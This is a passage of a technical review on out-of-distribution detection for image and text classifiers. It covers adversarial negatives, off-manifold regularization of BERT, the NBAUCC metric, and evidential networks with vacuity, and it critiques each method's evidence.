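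A random step off the manifold is unlikely to land back on it when the codimension is high. If the circle lies in a 501-dimensional space, only one of its 500 normal directions points towards the centre. A random step of length 2 has a component of about 0.09 in that direction and ends almost exactly 2 away from the circle.

An adversarial step, however, may head towards the other class, as on the spheres. The two parallel squares have no curvature, but the direction that separates the classes is normal to the squares and leads straight from one to the other. A step of length 1 in that direction ends halfway between the classes, and a step of length 2 ends on the other square, at distance zero from the data. A random step of length 2 in 502 dimensions would end about 2 from the first square and 2.8 from the plane of the second.

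### Robust networks have gradients that follow the data

Adversarial training changes the direction of the gradient. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible features of the image for adversarially trained ones.

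They then took long PGD steps, with Euclidean lengths of 4 on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on a subset of ImageNet, compared with 1.5, 0.314 and 1 in adversarial training. Ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original image, while adversarially trained networks produced images that often looked like members of another class. Such an image makes a bad negative, like a point that lands on the other sphere. The evidence is visual, though, and a picture that looks like a bird to us may still be some distance from the manifold of bird photographs.

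Newer image methods depend on this property. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes that alter a classifier's prediction, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to steer generated images towards a chosen class.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the alignment through off-manifold robustness, meaning that the output changes less under normal noise than under tangential noise. For a small random perturbation u, the change in the output f is approximately ∇f · u. Its average square is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, and if u contains only normal directions, to the squared length of the gradient's normal part. Thus

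(mean squared change under normal noise) / (mean squared change under all noise) ≈ ‖normal part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

In the limit of small noise, a network is insensitive to noise perpendicular to the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues note that extending this equivalence to larger noise requires assumptions about curvature, although they expect image manifolds to be quite smooth.

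Robust training tends to produce such gradients because a network needs some tangential sensitivity to tell the classes apart, but can lose normal sensitivity without losing accuracy. Measurements on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to approximate the manifold, are consistent with this. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to normal noise than to tangential noise. As robust training was strengthened, tangential sensitivity at first stayed about constant while normal sensitivity fell below it. With still stronger training, tangential sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

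The alignment is far from complete even in the best robust networks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passed 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for real images of a class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, but the samples resembled real objects only for the classes whose sets had the lowest dimensions.

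These findings imply that there are plenty of confident errors for negatives to correct. They are less informative about the area around a training point, because the searches started from noise and stopped as soon as they succeeded, so much of the noise remains in the samples.

Training on negatives should affect the gradient differently, because the output has to change between the training point and the negative. But as training succeeds, a search that maximises the ordinary classification loss may start to lead towards real data. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, whereas a prediction that gives the original class a probability of only 1% has a loss of 4.6. The search therefore tends towards points that the network confidently assigns to another class. As the network becomes uncertain over most of the space off the manifold, a larger share of the points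 it still classifies confidently are genuine members of other classes, and a search with a large radius can reach them.

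## Off-manifold regularization of BERT

Kong and colleagues use adversarial steps to make negatives for text. They start from BERT, a language model trained on a large body of text, and train it further, or fine-tune it, on labelled examples of one classification task. The resulting classifiers are accurate but overconfident. On 15 of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, BERT classified 87.4% of test posts correctly, compared with 83.9% for an older convolutional network. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 9.5%, compared with 4.0% for the convolutional network. BERT also gave confident answers to posts from the five topics missing from its training data.

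Their training loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy:

cross-entropy + λ_on · R_on + λ_off · R_off

The off-manifold term R_off trains the model to be uncertain on negatives, and the on-manifold term R_on is meant to correct its confidence on ordinary inputs. Both terms have a weight of 1 in all the main experiments.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word cannot be changed slightly, because a text model receives each word as an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Each entry is equivalent to a long vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) notes this limitation and instead perturbs word embeddings, which can be changed slightly in any direction.

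Kong and colleagues likewise perturb the embeddings that enter BERT. BERT-base represents each token (a word or part of one) with 768 numbers. Kong and colleagues cut newsgroup posts off at 150 tokens, so a post has up to 115,200 coordinates. A perturbed post no longer corresponds to any wording, and therefore nobody can read it to judge whether it still belongs to its topic.

### The off-manifold step

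For each training text x with label y, the algorithm makes one negative, using a radius δ of 0.001:

1. Draw a random number between −δ and δ for each coordinate and add it to x. The result is a random point in the ℓ∞ ball around x.
2. From this point, take one step of size δ along the sign of the gradient of the classification loss, with the original label y.
3. Project the result onto the sphere, so that the largest change to any coordinate of x is exactly δ.
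4. Train the model to give a prediction with high entropy at this point.

Suppose the random start changes a coordinate by +0.0004 and the gradient's sign is positive. The step brings the change to 0.0014, and the projection cuts it back to 0.001. If the random start is −0.0004 instead, the change after the step is 0.0006, and the projection doesn't change it. About half of the coordinates end at the full 0.001, and the rest are spread between 0 and 0.001. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 0.023 for each token and about 0.28 for a whole post of 150 tokens.

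Formally, each negative is the point on the sphere with the highest loss, which would normally take many steps to approximate. Kong and colleagues found that a single step from a random start was enough for training. The algorithm makes new negatives for every batch, so they change along with the model.

The entropy in the last step is

H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

which is zero for a certain prediction and log K for a uniform prediction over K classes. Maximising it has the same optimum as the loss of Lee and colleagues, KL(U ‖ p), but the two differ in how hard they push. With 20 classes and a top probability of 99.9%, the gradient with respect to the top class's score is about 0.95 for KL(U ‖ p) and 0.01 for the entropy. The entropy term is therefore weakest on the negatives about which the model is most overconfident. Kong and colleagues do not report how confident BERT was on new negatives,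 so it is unclear how much this mattered.

### The on-manifold term

The on-manifold term is for calibration on in-distribution text. For each training text, the algorithm picks a random partner from the same batch and changes the text's embeddings by at most 0.0001 per coordinate, so that BERT's internal features move towards those of the partner. The target mixes the two labels in the proportion 90 to 10. If a post about hockey has a partner about space, the target is 90% hockey and 10% space. With 20 topics, most partners come from another class, so the target rarely rewards complete certainty. (The paper's formula for the distance between features is actually the cosine similarity, which would have to be maximised, not minimised.)

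Kong and colleagues regard these points as on the manifold because the direction comes from learned features and the step is short. They contrast this with mixup, a common technique that creates points on a straight line between two training inputs. Those points may be off the manifold.

### NBAUCC, a score that depends on the threshold

To detect OOD text, Kong and colleagues flag every input on which the model's confidence is below a threshold τ. They score each threshold by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are OOD) and recall (the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags). Their summary score, the normalized bounded area under the calibration curve (NBAUCC), is the average F1 over 50 evenly spaced thresholds from 0.01 to 0.5.

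They prefer it to AUROC because AUROC depends only on the ranking of the inputs. Their example has two models and four inputs:

| Model | Confidence on two ID inputs | Confidence on two OOD inputs | AUROC | NBAUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.85 | 100% | 0 |
| Well calibrated | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.10, 0.15 | 100% | 0.773 |

The miscalibrated model separates the inputs perfectly only if the threshold is between 0.85 and 0.90. At thresholds up to 0.5 it flags nothing, so its NBAUCC is zero. The well-calibrated model separates them perfectly at any threshold between 0.15 and 0.90. Its F1 is zero up to 0.10, two thirds between 0.10 and 0.15 (where it catches one of the two OOD inputs), and 1 between 0.15 and 0.5. NBAUCC's upper limit of 0.5 reflects the view that a calibrated model should have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so a user should not need a high threshold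 to catch them.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, make the same complaint about AUROC for images. They instead average the rates of both kinds of error over all thresholds. If uncertainty is 1 minus confidence, this average error equals the average of the mean uncertainty on ID inputs and the mean confidence on OOD inputs. It is 0.45 for the miscalibrated model above and 0.10 for the other. Average error can reverse a ranking based on AUROC, as it did for two detectors trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on other small photographs. ODIN had the higher AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) but also the higher average error (33.6% against 26.4%).

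Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also list sensitivity to rescaling the confidences as a weakness, and NBAUCC shares it. Raising the miscalibrated model's four confidences to the tenth power gives 0.35 and 0.60 for the ID inputs and 0.11 and 0.20 for the OOD inputs. The model and its ranking of the inputs are unchanged, yet its NBAUCC rises from 0 to about 0.67.

### Results on six datasets

The six datasets come from three sources: 20 Newsgroups, scientific articles in 134 fields from Web of Science, and questions in ten categories from Yahoo Answers. Each source has a far OOD test, which uses text from an unrelated dataset, and a near OOD test, which uses classes left out of training. The baselines are plain BERT and seven calibration methods. The table gives NBAUCC in percent. The last column gives a reference value, calculated from the test set sizes, for a model that is almost equally unsure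 about every input.

| Training data | OOD inputs | BERT | Best baseline | Both extra terms | Equally unsure about everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Movie reviews | 21.65 | 47.00 | 63.92 | 29.3 |
| Web of Science | News | 49.84 | 58.48 | 71.13 | 44.7 |
| Yahoo Answers | Business reviews | 13.88 | 23.47 | 29.40 | 44.7 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 2.66 | 8.78 | 9.69 | 32.4 |
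| 100 science fields | 34 held-out fields | 23.12 | 28.12 | 35.60 | 40.0 |
| 8 Yahoo categories | 2 held-out categories | 8.35 | 13.78 | 14.94 | 25.3 |

The method scores higher than the others tested on every dataset. Its lead is largest on movie reviews and less than one point on held-out newsgroups. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.53% on 20 Newsgroups compared with 84.55% for plain BERT. The calibration error fell from 11.61% to 4.43%.

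The reference values show how much NBAUCC rewards low confidence. In the test with held-out newsgroups, 1,699 of the 7,532 posts are OOD, so flagging every post gives an F1 of 36.8%. A model that gives each of 15 classes a probability of about 1/15 flags everything at 44 of the 50 thresholds and scores 32.4. Dividing BERT's class scores by a very large constant would produce such a model, and it would ruin the calibration without changing any predicted class. The method beats the reference value only on movie reviews and news. On held-out newsgroups, a score of 9.69 means that the model probably still gave most of the unfamiliar posts a confidence above 50%. Comparing methods by NBAUCC is informative only because Kong and colleagues also report calibration error.

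The comparison also somewhat favours the new method. Kong and colleagues chose the baselines' settings for the lowest calibration error rather than the best detection. No baseline trains on negatives, so the experiments do not compare the perturbed embeddings with real auxiliary outliers. Kong and colleagues report statistically significant leads, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625 with five runs per dataset.

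### Removing each term in turn

The ablation trains BERT with each extra term alone. With only the on-manifold term, the best radius depended on the test, so the table includes two radii.

| Extra terms | Accuracy, 15 newsgroups | NBAUCC, held-out newsgroups | Accuracy, 20 newsgroups | NBAUCC, movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.42 | 2.66 | 84.55 | 21.65 |
| Off-manifold only | 86.48 | 6.22 | 83.90 | 55.40 |
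| On-manifold only, radius 0.01 | 88.73 | 7.94 | 85.60 | 35.80 |
| On-manifold only, radius 0.0001 | 87.93 | 5.33 | 85.12 | 43.87 |
| Both | 87.44 | 9.69 | 84.53 | 63.92 |

On movie reviews, the off-manifold term alone accounts for most of the improvement but lowers accuracy by 0.65 points. On held-out newsgroups, it helps less than the on-manifold term, which uses no negatives. If the thresholds run up to 1 instead of 0.5, the near OOD score is 22.83 with the on-manifold term alone and 23.20 with both, so the negatives add almost nothing there.

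The entropy regularized loss, one of the baselines, is a useful comparison because it penalises confident predictions at the training points without moving them. It scored 47.00 on movie reviews and 8.78 on held-out newsgroups, while the off-manifold term alone scored 55.40 and 6.22. Moving the points first therefore helped on the far OOD test and hurt on the near one, although Kong and colleagues tuned only the baseline's penalty weight. They did not try random steps of the same size, which would have separated the effect of the adversarial direction from the effect of perturbing the points at all.

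### An assumed distance from the manifold

Kong and colleagues assumed that their negatives lie off the data manifold but never measured the distance. The experiments they cite used images and spheres, which differ from text embeddings. Each entry in BERT's vocabulary has one fixed vector, and every real text is a sequence of these vectors. Strictly speaking, any perturbation therefore produces an input that no real text has, including the perturbations that Kong and colleagues regard as on-manifold. OOD text consists of the same vectors in other combinations, so the negatives do not resemble it at BERT's input. Any benefit must come from how the later layers transform the negatives.

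The perturbation radius also does not separate on-manifold from off-manifold points. In the ablation, on-manifold points had a radius of 0.01, ten times that of the negatives, yet using them as examples of their classes raised accuracy by more than a point. Virtual adversarial training, another baseline, perturbs the embeddings by up to 0.001, the same radius as the negatives, but has the opposite target because it trains the model to keep its prediction.

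The adversarial direction probably matters here because it changes the model's internal features enough for the model to learn different answers for the original and perturbed inputs, rather than because of the geometry. BERT's word vectors have lengths on the order of 1, so a change of 0.023 per token is small and unlikely to bring a vector closer to another word's. If the network is roughly linear over such a short step and the gradient's coordinates have similar sizes, a step along the gradient's signs changes the loss a few hundred times as much as a random step of the same size. A random step would barely change the model's features, so training would require the model to be both confident and uncertain about effectively the same input.

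It is also doubtful that word embeddings form a manifold at all. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the vocabularies of the language models GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia. On a smooth manifold of dimension k, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token grows roughly as r^k, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope k. For the symbol # in GPT-2, the slope was about 53 and the test found no irregularity. But all four models had tokens at which the slope changed too abruptly for a smooth, gently curved manifold.

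Robinson and colleagues tested single tokens rather than whole texts, and did not test BERT. However, they proved that longer contexts do not reliably remove the irregularities. If there is no manifold, a method cannot check its negatives by measuring their distance from it, and needs another way to check them. One option is to compare how clean and adversarial embeddings use rarely used directions, as *GeoDetect* does. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for these negatives.

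### Later methods for text

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, check each negative's distance from the training classes as they create it. They mask words in a training text one at a time, choosing those that receive the most attention in the model. After each word, they compute the text's Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class, which is a distance in the model's features scaled by their spread. They stop when this distance exceeds that of every training text. In a post about hockey, they might mask "goalie", then "puck", until too little remains to identify its class. Each negative therefore has a measured distance, but only in the model's own features, and a single extreme training text can set the cutoff. Kim and colleagues do not compare their method with that of Kong and colleagues.

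*DROID* (2025), a detector for requests that a dialogue system cannot handle, uses no adversarial steps. It picks two training sentences from different classes and takes a uniformly random point on the line segment between their feature vectors as a negative. This needs no gradient with respect to the input, but it places one negative in ten within 5% of the segment's length from one of the two training sentences. Kong and colleagues give points between two classes a mixture of the two labels, whereas *DROID* treats them as belonging to neither class.

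Hu and Khan reuse the off-manifold negatives together with auxiliary outliers. The method appears not to have been re-tested on large language models from 2025 or 2026, and the far OOD test on which it did best has since become easy without negatives. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, without fine-tuning and scored each text by its distance from the 20 Newsgroups training data in the model's features. The AUROC against movie reviews was 100.0%, compared with 98.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also reached 100.0% on this pair by dividing a text's probability under the original Llama 2 by its probability under a fine-tuned copy. A high AUROC does not imply a high NBAUCC, but it is enough to detect the reviews with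 a suitable threshold.

Held-out classes remain harder. When Uppaal and colleagues split a set of news headlines into known and unknown categories, the distance score had an AUROC of 55.0% or 81.6% without fine-tuning, depending on the distance measure, and 87.7% or 92.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. Better training would therefore be most useful for near OOD text, which is also where the off-manifold term helped least.

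The results for BERT may not carry over to larger models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that the embeddings of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters spread evenly over all directions, whereas those of the BERT family concentrate in a few. A radius that works for BERT may therefore be wrong for these models.

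## Training for lack of evidence in text classifiers

Kong and colleagues trained BERT to give every class equal probability on adversarial negatives. Hu and Khan keep these negatives, add real auxiliary outliers and change the training target. Their classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and the target for a negative is no evidence for any class. They also compare perturbed embeddings with real outliers, which Kong and colleagues did not do.

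### Evidence, vacuity and dissonance

The classifier is an evidential neural network, a design that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir published in 2018. It replaces the softmax with a function whose outputs cannot be negative. The output r_k is the evidence for class k and works like a count of past observations of that class. Adding 1 to each output gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, α_k = r_k + 1. With K classes and a total strength S = α₁ + … + α_K, the network's output has three parts:

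- the expected probability of class k, α_k / S
- the belief in class k, b_k = r_k / S
- the vacuity, K / S

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence for any class, and it approaches 0 as evidence accumulates, whichever classes the evidence supports.

A second measure, dissonance, is high when the evidence conflicts:

dissonance = Σ_k b_k · [ Σ_{j≠k} b_j · Bal(j, k) ] / [ Σ_{j≠k} b_j ]

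Bal(j, k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k)

The balance Bal is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. With two classes, dissonance is twice the smaller belief. Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, set dissonance to zero when there is no evidence.

Hu and Khan illustrate the measures with a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. The values below follow from the formulas.

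| Input | α | Expected probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scathing review | (1, 99) | 1%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A review with praise and criticism | (50, 50) | 50%, 50% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "Deep learning is data hungry" | (1, 1) | 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixed review is an ambiguous ID input, and the sentence about deep learning is OOD. Entropy depends only on the expected probabilities, which are the same for both, so any entropy threshold that flags one also flags the other. Any vacuity threshold between 0.02 and 1 separates them. An ordinary classifier loses information about the amount of evidence in the softmax, because adding the same constant to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The evidential network uses the overall size of its outputs as well as their proportions.

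Vacuity may have only a small practical advantage over entropy once a network has trained on suitable negatives. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020) trained evidential image classifiers on negatives from a GAN and tested both measures on the same networks. Over 11 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the AUROC with vacuity was at most 0.9 points higher than with entropy. This largest gap was on the pair of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (99.5% against 98.6%).

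The definition of vacuity does not guarantee that it will be high far from the training data, and Zhao and colleagues note that ordinary evidential training does not necessarily make it high there. A network can output a large r_k for an input unlike anything in its training data, just as a softmax network can output a high probability. Negatives are therefore as important here as in the earlier methods.

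### The loss and the training loop

For a labelled text, the classification loss is the expected squared distance between the true label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. With y_k = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p̂_k = α_k / S, it equals

Σ_k [ (y_k − p̂_k)² + p̂_k(1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1) ]

The second part of the loss is the variance, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the second class is correct, the total loss is 0.0004 for the output (1, 99), 0.505 for (50, 50) and 0.667 for (1, 1). On labelled texts, having no evidence therefore gives a higher loss than having conflicting evidence.

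The full loss has four terms:

classification loss on ID texts
+ β_in · mean vacuity on ID texts
− β_oe · mean vacuity on auxiliary outliers
− β_ad · mean vacuity on adversarial negatives

The minus signs mean that training raises vacuity on both kinds of negatives. Hu and Khan expect real outliers to improve detection in general and adversarial negatives to improve it close to the training data. The outliers are sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Sentences made of random words did not help, which Hu and Khan attribute to a lack of meaning.

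Each iteration makes three separate updates to the network:

1. Draw a batch of labelled texts, and reduce the classification loss and the weighted vacuity on them.
2. Draw a batch of Wikipedia sentences and increase the vacuity on them.
3. Perturb the embeddings of the labelled texts and increase the vacuity on the results.

The perturbation is nearly the same as that of Kong and colleagues, but its radius is 0.01, ten times theirs.

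Like raising entropy, raising vacuity corrects the most overconfident negatives least. With two classes, removing one unit of evidence raises vacuity by only 0.0002 when the total strength is 100, but by 0.17 when it is 4.

### Results with BERT

Hu and Khan trained classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, on TREC (short questions in 50 categories) and on SST (sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment). They tested each against five other sources:

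- SNLI, short sentences from a dataset for testing logical inference
- IMDB, film reviews
- Multi30K, image captions
- WMT16, text from a translation benchmark
- Yelp, restaurant reviews

The table gives the mean AUROC, in percent, over these five tests. Ordinary BERT uses softmax confidence, and the other four columns show evidential versions of BERT.

| Training data | Ordinary BERT | No negatives | Outliers only | Adversarial only | Both |
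|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 91.75 | 68.85 | 99.10 | 95.30 | 99.69 |
| TREC | 63.46 | 68.34 | 99.52 | 82.66 | 99.44 |
| SST | 75.59 | 69.00 | 87.76 | 89.47 | 91.92 |

Both kinds of negatives give a much higher mean than the evidential network without negatives, but that network is a weak baseline. On 20 Newsgroups it is 23 points worse than ordinary BERT, so most of the 26-point gain from adversarial negatives only recovers what was lost by switching to an evidential output. The gain over ordinary BERT is less than 4 points. Hu and Khan also describe scoring the evidential network without negatives by entropy and their own models by vacuity, so the negatives may not account for all of the difference between them.

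Real outliers did better than adversarial negatives on 20 Newsgroups and TREC, but slightly worse on SST. Among classifiers with a softmax, outlier exposure beat the method of Kong and colleagues on all three training sets, with means of 98.62, 95.34 and 86.65 against 95.74, 76.79 and 81.80. Replacing the softmax with an evidential output while keeping the same outliers added only 0.5, 4.2 and 1.1 points, so the choice of negatives mattered more than the choice of output.

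The ablation also changes more than one thing at a time. The adversarial term has a weight of 1 when used alone, but 0.1 in the mixture on two of the three training sets. The weight β_in also differs between some versions.

### Gains and losses on single tests

The means conceal large differences between tests. These are the AUROCs for SST and TREC, in percent:

| Training data | OOD inputs | No negatives | Outliers only | Adversarial only | Both |
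|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | IMDB | 63.1 | 79.5 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| SST | Yelp | 63.8 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 97.0 |
| SST | WMT16 | 59.1 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 77.2 |
| SST | SNLI | 74.7 | 95.2 | 85.9 | 93.4 |
| SST | Multi30K | 84.3 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 94.2 |
| TREC | IMDB | 53.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| TREC | Yelp | 63.7 | 99.4 | 94.9 | 98.9 |
| TREC | WMT16 | 47.5 | 99.6 | 91.3 | 99.3 |
| TREC | SNLI | 86.0 | 100.0 | 68.6 | 99.3 |
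| TREC | Multi30K | 91.0 | 98.6 | 59.2 | 100.0 |

Adversarial negatives are most useful for telling SST from IMDB. Both consist of film reviews, so the Wikipedia sentences used as outliers are poor examples of how they differ. At the threshold that catches 90% of IMDB reviews, the model trained with outliers wrongly flags 76.5% of SST sentences, compared with 13.3% for the model trained with adversarial negatives and 0.4% for the model trained with both. It is debatable whether a detector should flag IMDB reviews at all, because they have a sentiment and the classifier's two labels apply to them.

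On TREC, training with adversarial negatives alone sharply lowered the AUROC in two tests, from 86.0% to 68.6% against SNLI and from 91.0% to 59.2% against Multi30K. Hu and Khan say only that both kinds of negatives improve the evidential network, which is true on average but not in these tests. Random variation in the choice of test inputs is unlikely to explain the drops. With 500 ID questions and 100 OOD inputs, which fits the reported ratio of five to one, the standard error of an AUROC near 69% is about 3 points. Variation between training runs could be larger, but Hu and Khan do not report it.

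Adding adversarial negatives to real outliers raised the AUROC on 5 of the 15 tests, made no difference on 3 and lowered it on 7. The losses were below 2 points, while the gain on SST against IMDB was 18 points. The improvement in the mean on SST comes entirely from the two sets of reviews. Against WMT16, the mixture was slightly worse than ordinary BERT, which reached 79.2%.

Text length may explain part of the pattern. SNLI sentences and Multi30K captions are about as short as TREC questions, while IMDB and Yelp reviews are usually much longer. On both training sets, adversarial negatives helped most against the longer texts and least, or not at all, against the shortest ones. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found that the AUROC of a different detector of unusual text fell from 91.9% to 53.0% on spam when the normal and spam messages were of similar length. Hu and Khan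 did not control for length, so it is unclear from their tests whether BERT learned about content or about length from the adversarial negatives.

### Recurrent networks and the rich-features explanation

Hu and Khan report that adversarial negatives did not significantly improve GRUs or LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network that process a text one word at a time, but they give no figures for these runs. Their published GRU results use only real outliers, which worked well, with mean AUROCs of 96.8% on 20 Newsgroups, 99.4% on TREC and 93.0% on SST.

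They attribute this to the rich features in BERT's pretrained embeddings, which lead to more useful adversarial examples. This is plausible, because the gradient can only point towards features that the network has learned. But BERT also differs from the recurrent networks in architecture, size and probably embedding scale, so a radius of 0.01 could be a large step in one model and a negligible one in the other. Comparing a pretrained BERT with a randomly initialised one, each with its own best radius, would isolate the effect of pretraining.

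In support, Hu and Khan credit Hu and colleagues with finding that image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 generate better adversarial examples for this purpose than those trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers with less varied features. The cited paper does not contain this finding. Its closest figures are for ACET, Hein and colleagues' method of perturbing noise images towards high confidence and training on the results. The table gives the change in AUROC from softmax confidence to ACET, in percentage points.

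| Training data | First OOD test | Second OOD test | Third OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.1 (CIFAR-100) | +0.7 (SVHN) | +0.3 (classrooms) |
| SVHN | +1.1 (CIFAR-10) | +0.7 (CIFAR-100) | +2.1 (classrooms) |

If anything, ACET helped more on SVHN. This doesn't refute the claim, because ACET perturbs noise instead of training images, but it doesn't support it either. Hu and colleagues do argue that negatives close to the data have a limited effect alone, and that distant negatives are equally important. That agrees with the good results from real outliers on text.

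### Does vacuity measure a lack of evidence?

If evidence works like a count of observations, vacuity on familiar inputs should fall as the training set grows. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for a wide class of evidential losses it does not. Let η(x) be the true class probabilities for an input x. They showed that training fits the network's output to a fixed target:

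α(x) = α₀ + ν · η(x)

Here α₀ is usually 1 for every class, and ν is the inverse of a regularisation weight that the user chooses. With two classes and ν = 98, the target is (1, 99) for an input that certainly belongs to the second class and (50, 50) for one that is equally likely to belong to either. The vacuity is 0.02 in both cases, regardless of the size of the training set. In experiments on images, accuracy rose with the amount of training data, while the networks' uncertainty estimates hardly changed.

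The theorem does not exactly cover Hu and Khan's loss, because that loss has no regulariser tying the Dirichlet distribution to α₀. But a form of the objection still applies, because the variance part of the squared error keeps falling as S grows. The best output for any labelled text therefore has unlimited evidence, even if the network was trained on only one text like it. In both cases, low vacuity means that an input resembles the ID texts more than the negatives, and does not show how many similar texts the network was trained on.

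Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors. These detectors sum the exponentials of an ordinary classifier's scores and are trained to make that sum high on ID inputs and low on OOD inputs. The strength S has the same role in an evidential network, and ranking inputs by K/S reverses the ranking by S. Detection can therefore work even though the uncertainty has no statistical meaning, and Shen and colleagues still recommend evidential networks as an efficient way to do it. They also found that the benefit of training on OOD data was sensitive to the network's architecture. This may also explain the failure with recurrent networks, although their experiments used images.

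According to Shen and colleagues, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) argues that the epistemic uncertainty these methods estimate does not match a suitable reference distribution. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) proved that a network that fits its training data perfectly has the same vacuity at every training point, and that the user's settings determine that vacuity.

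The most sympathetic reply accepts this result. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret vacuity as uncertainty about the class probabilities for one trained network. They measure this uncertainty by the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities, which for large S is approximately

(K − 1) / (2S)

It is therefore proportional to vacuity. This gives vacuity a Bayesian meaning, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fall to zero with unlimited data. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet distribution with a more flexible one and reports that this eases the problems in practice. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (Tang, 2026) derives a loss that stops the evidence from growing excessively.

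Two fixes make uncertainty depend on the amount of data. Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. With more data, the networks should agree more on ID inputs. This method was among the best in their OOD detection tests, but training several networks takes a lot of compute.

Carlotti and colleagues instead multiply the predicted class probabilities by the number of training inputs and by an estimate of how densely they lie around x. In effect, the evidence becomes the number of training inputs expected nearby. With about 98 clear examples of the second class nearby, the output is again (1, 99). With 9,800 examples, vacuity falls to 0.0002, and with none it is 1. This approach needs no negatives but requires a good density estimate. Shen and colleagues found that earlier evidential methods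 based on density could perform poorly even in moderate dimensions.

### Text detection in 2026

Detectors no longer need negatives for the far OOD tests that Hu and Khan used. Uppaal and colleagues computed distance scores without fine-tuning and got an error rate of 0% in many of their tests where the source or topic of the text changed. More recent detectors also use fixed pretrained features and need only ID text for fitting.

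*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) improves on the common practice of averaging a text's token embeddings before measuring its distance from the training data. Suppose each ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so the average cannot separate them. *AP-OOD* instead learns several weighted averages that emphasise different tokens.

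*AP-OOD* cut the mean error rate from 27.84% for the best earlier method to 4.67% in a test with news articles from one publisher as ID texts and four other sources as OOD texts. The threshold was set to accept 95% of ID texts. In a translation task, the rate fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%. The method can also train on auxiliary outliers. Hofmann and colleagues recommend that detectors be able to use even a small set of these, since a large and varied set is not always available.

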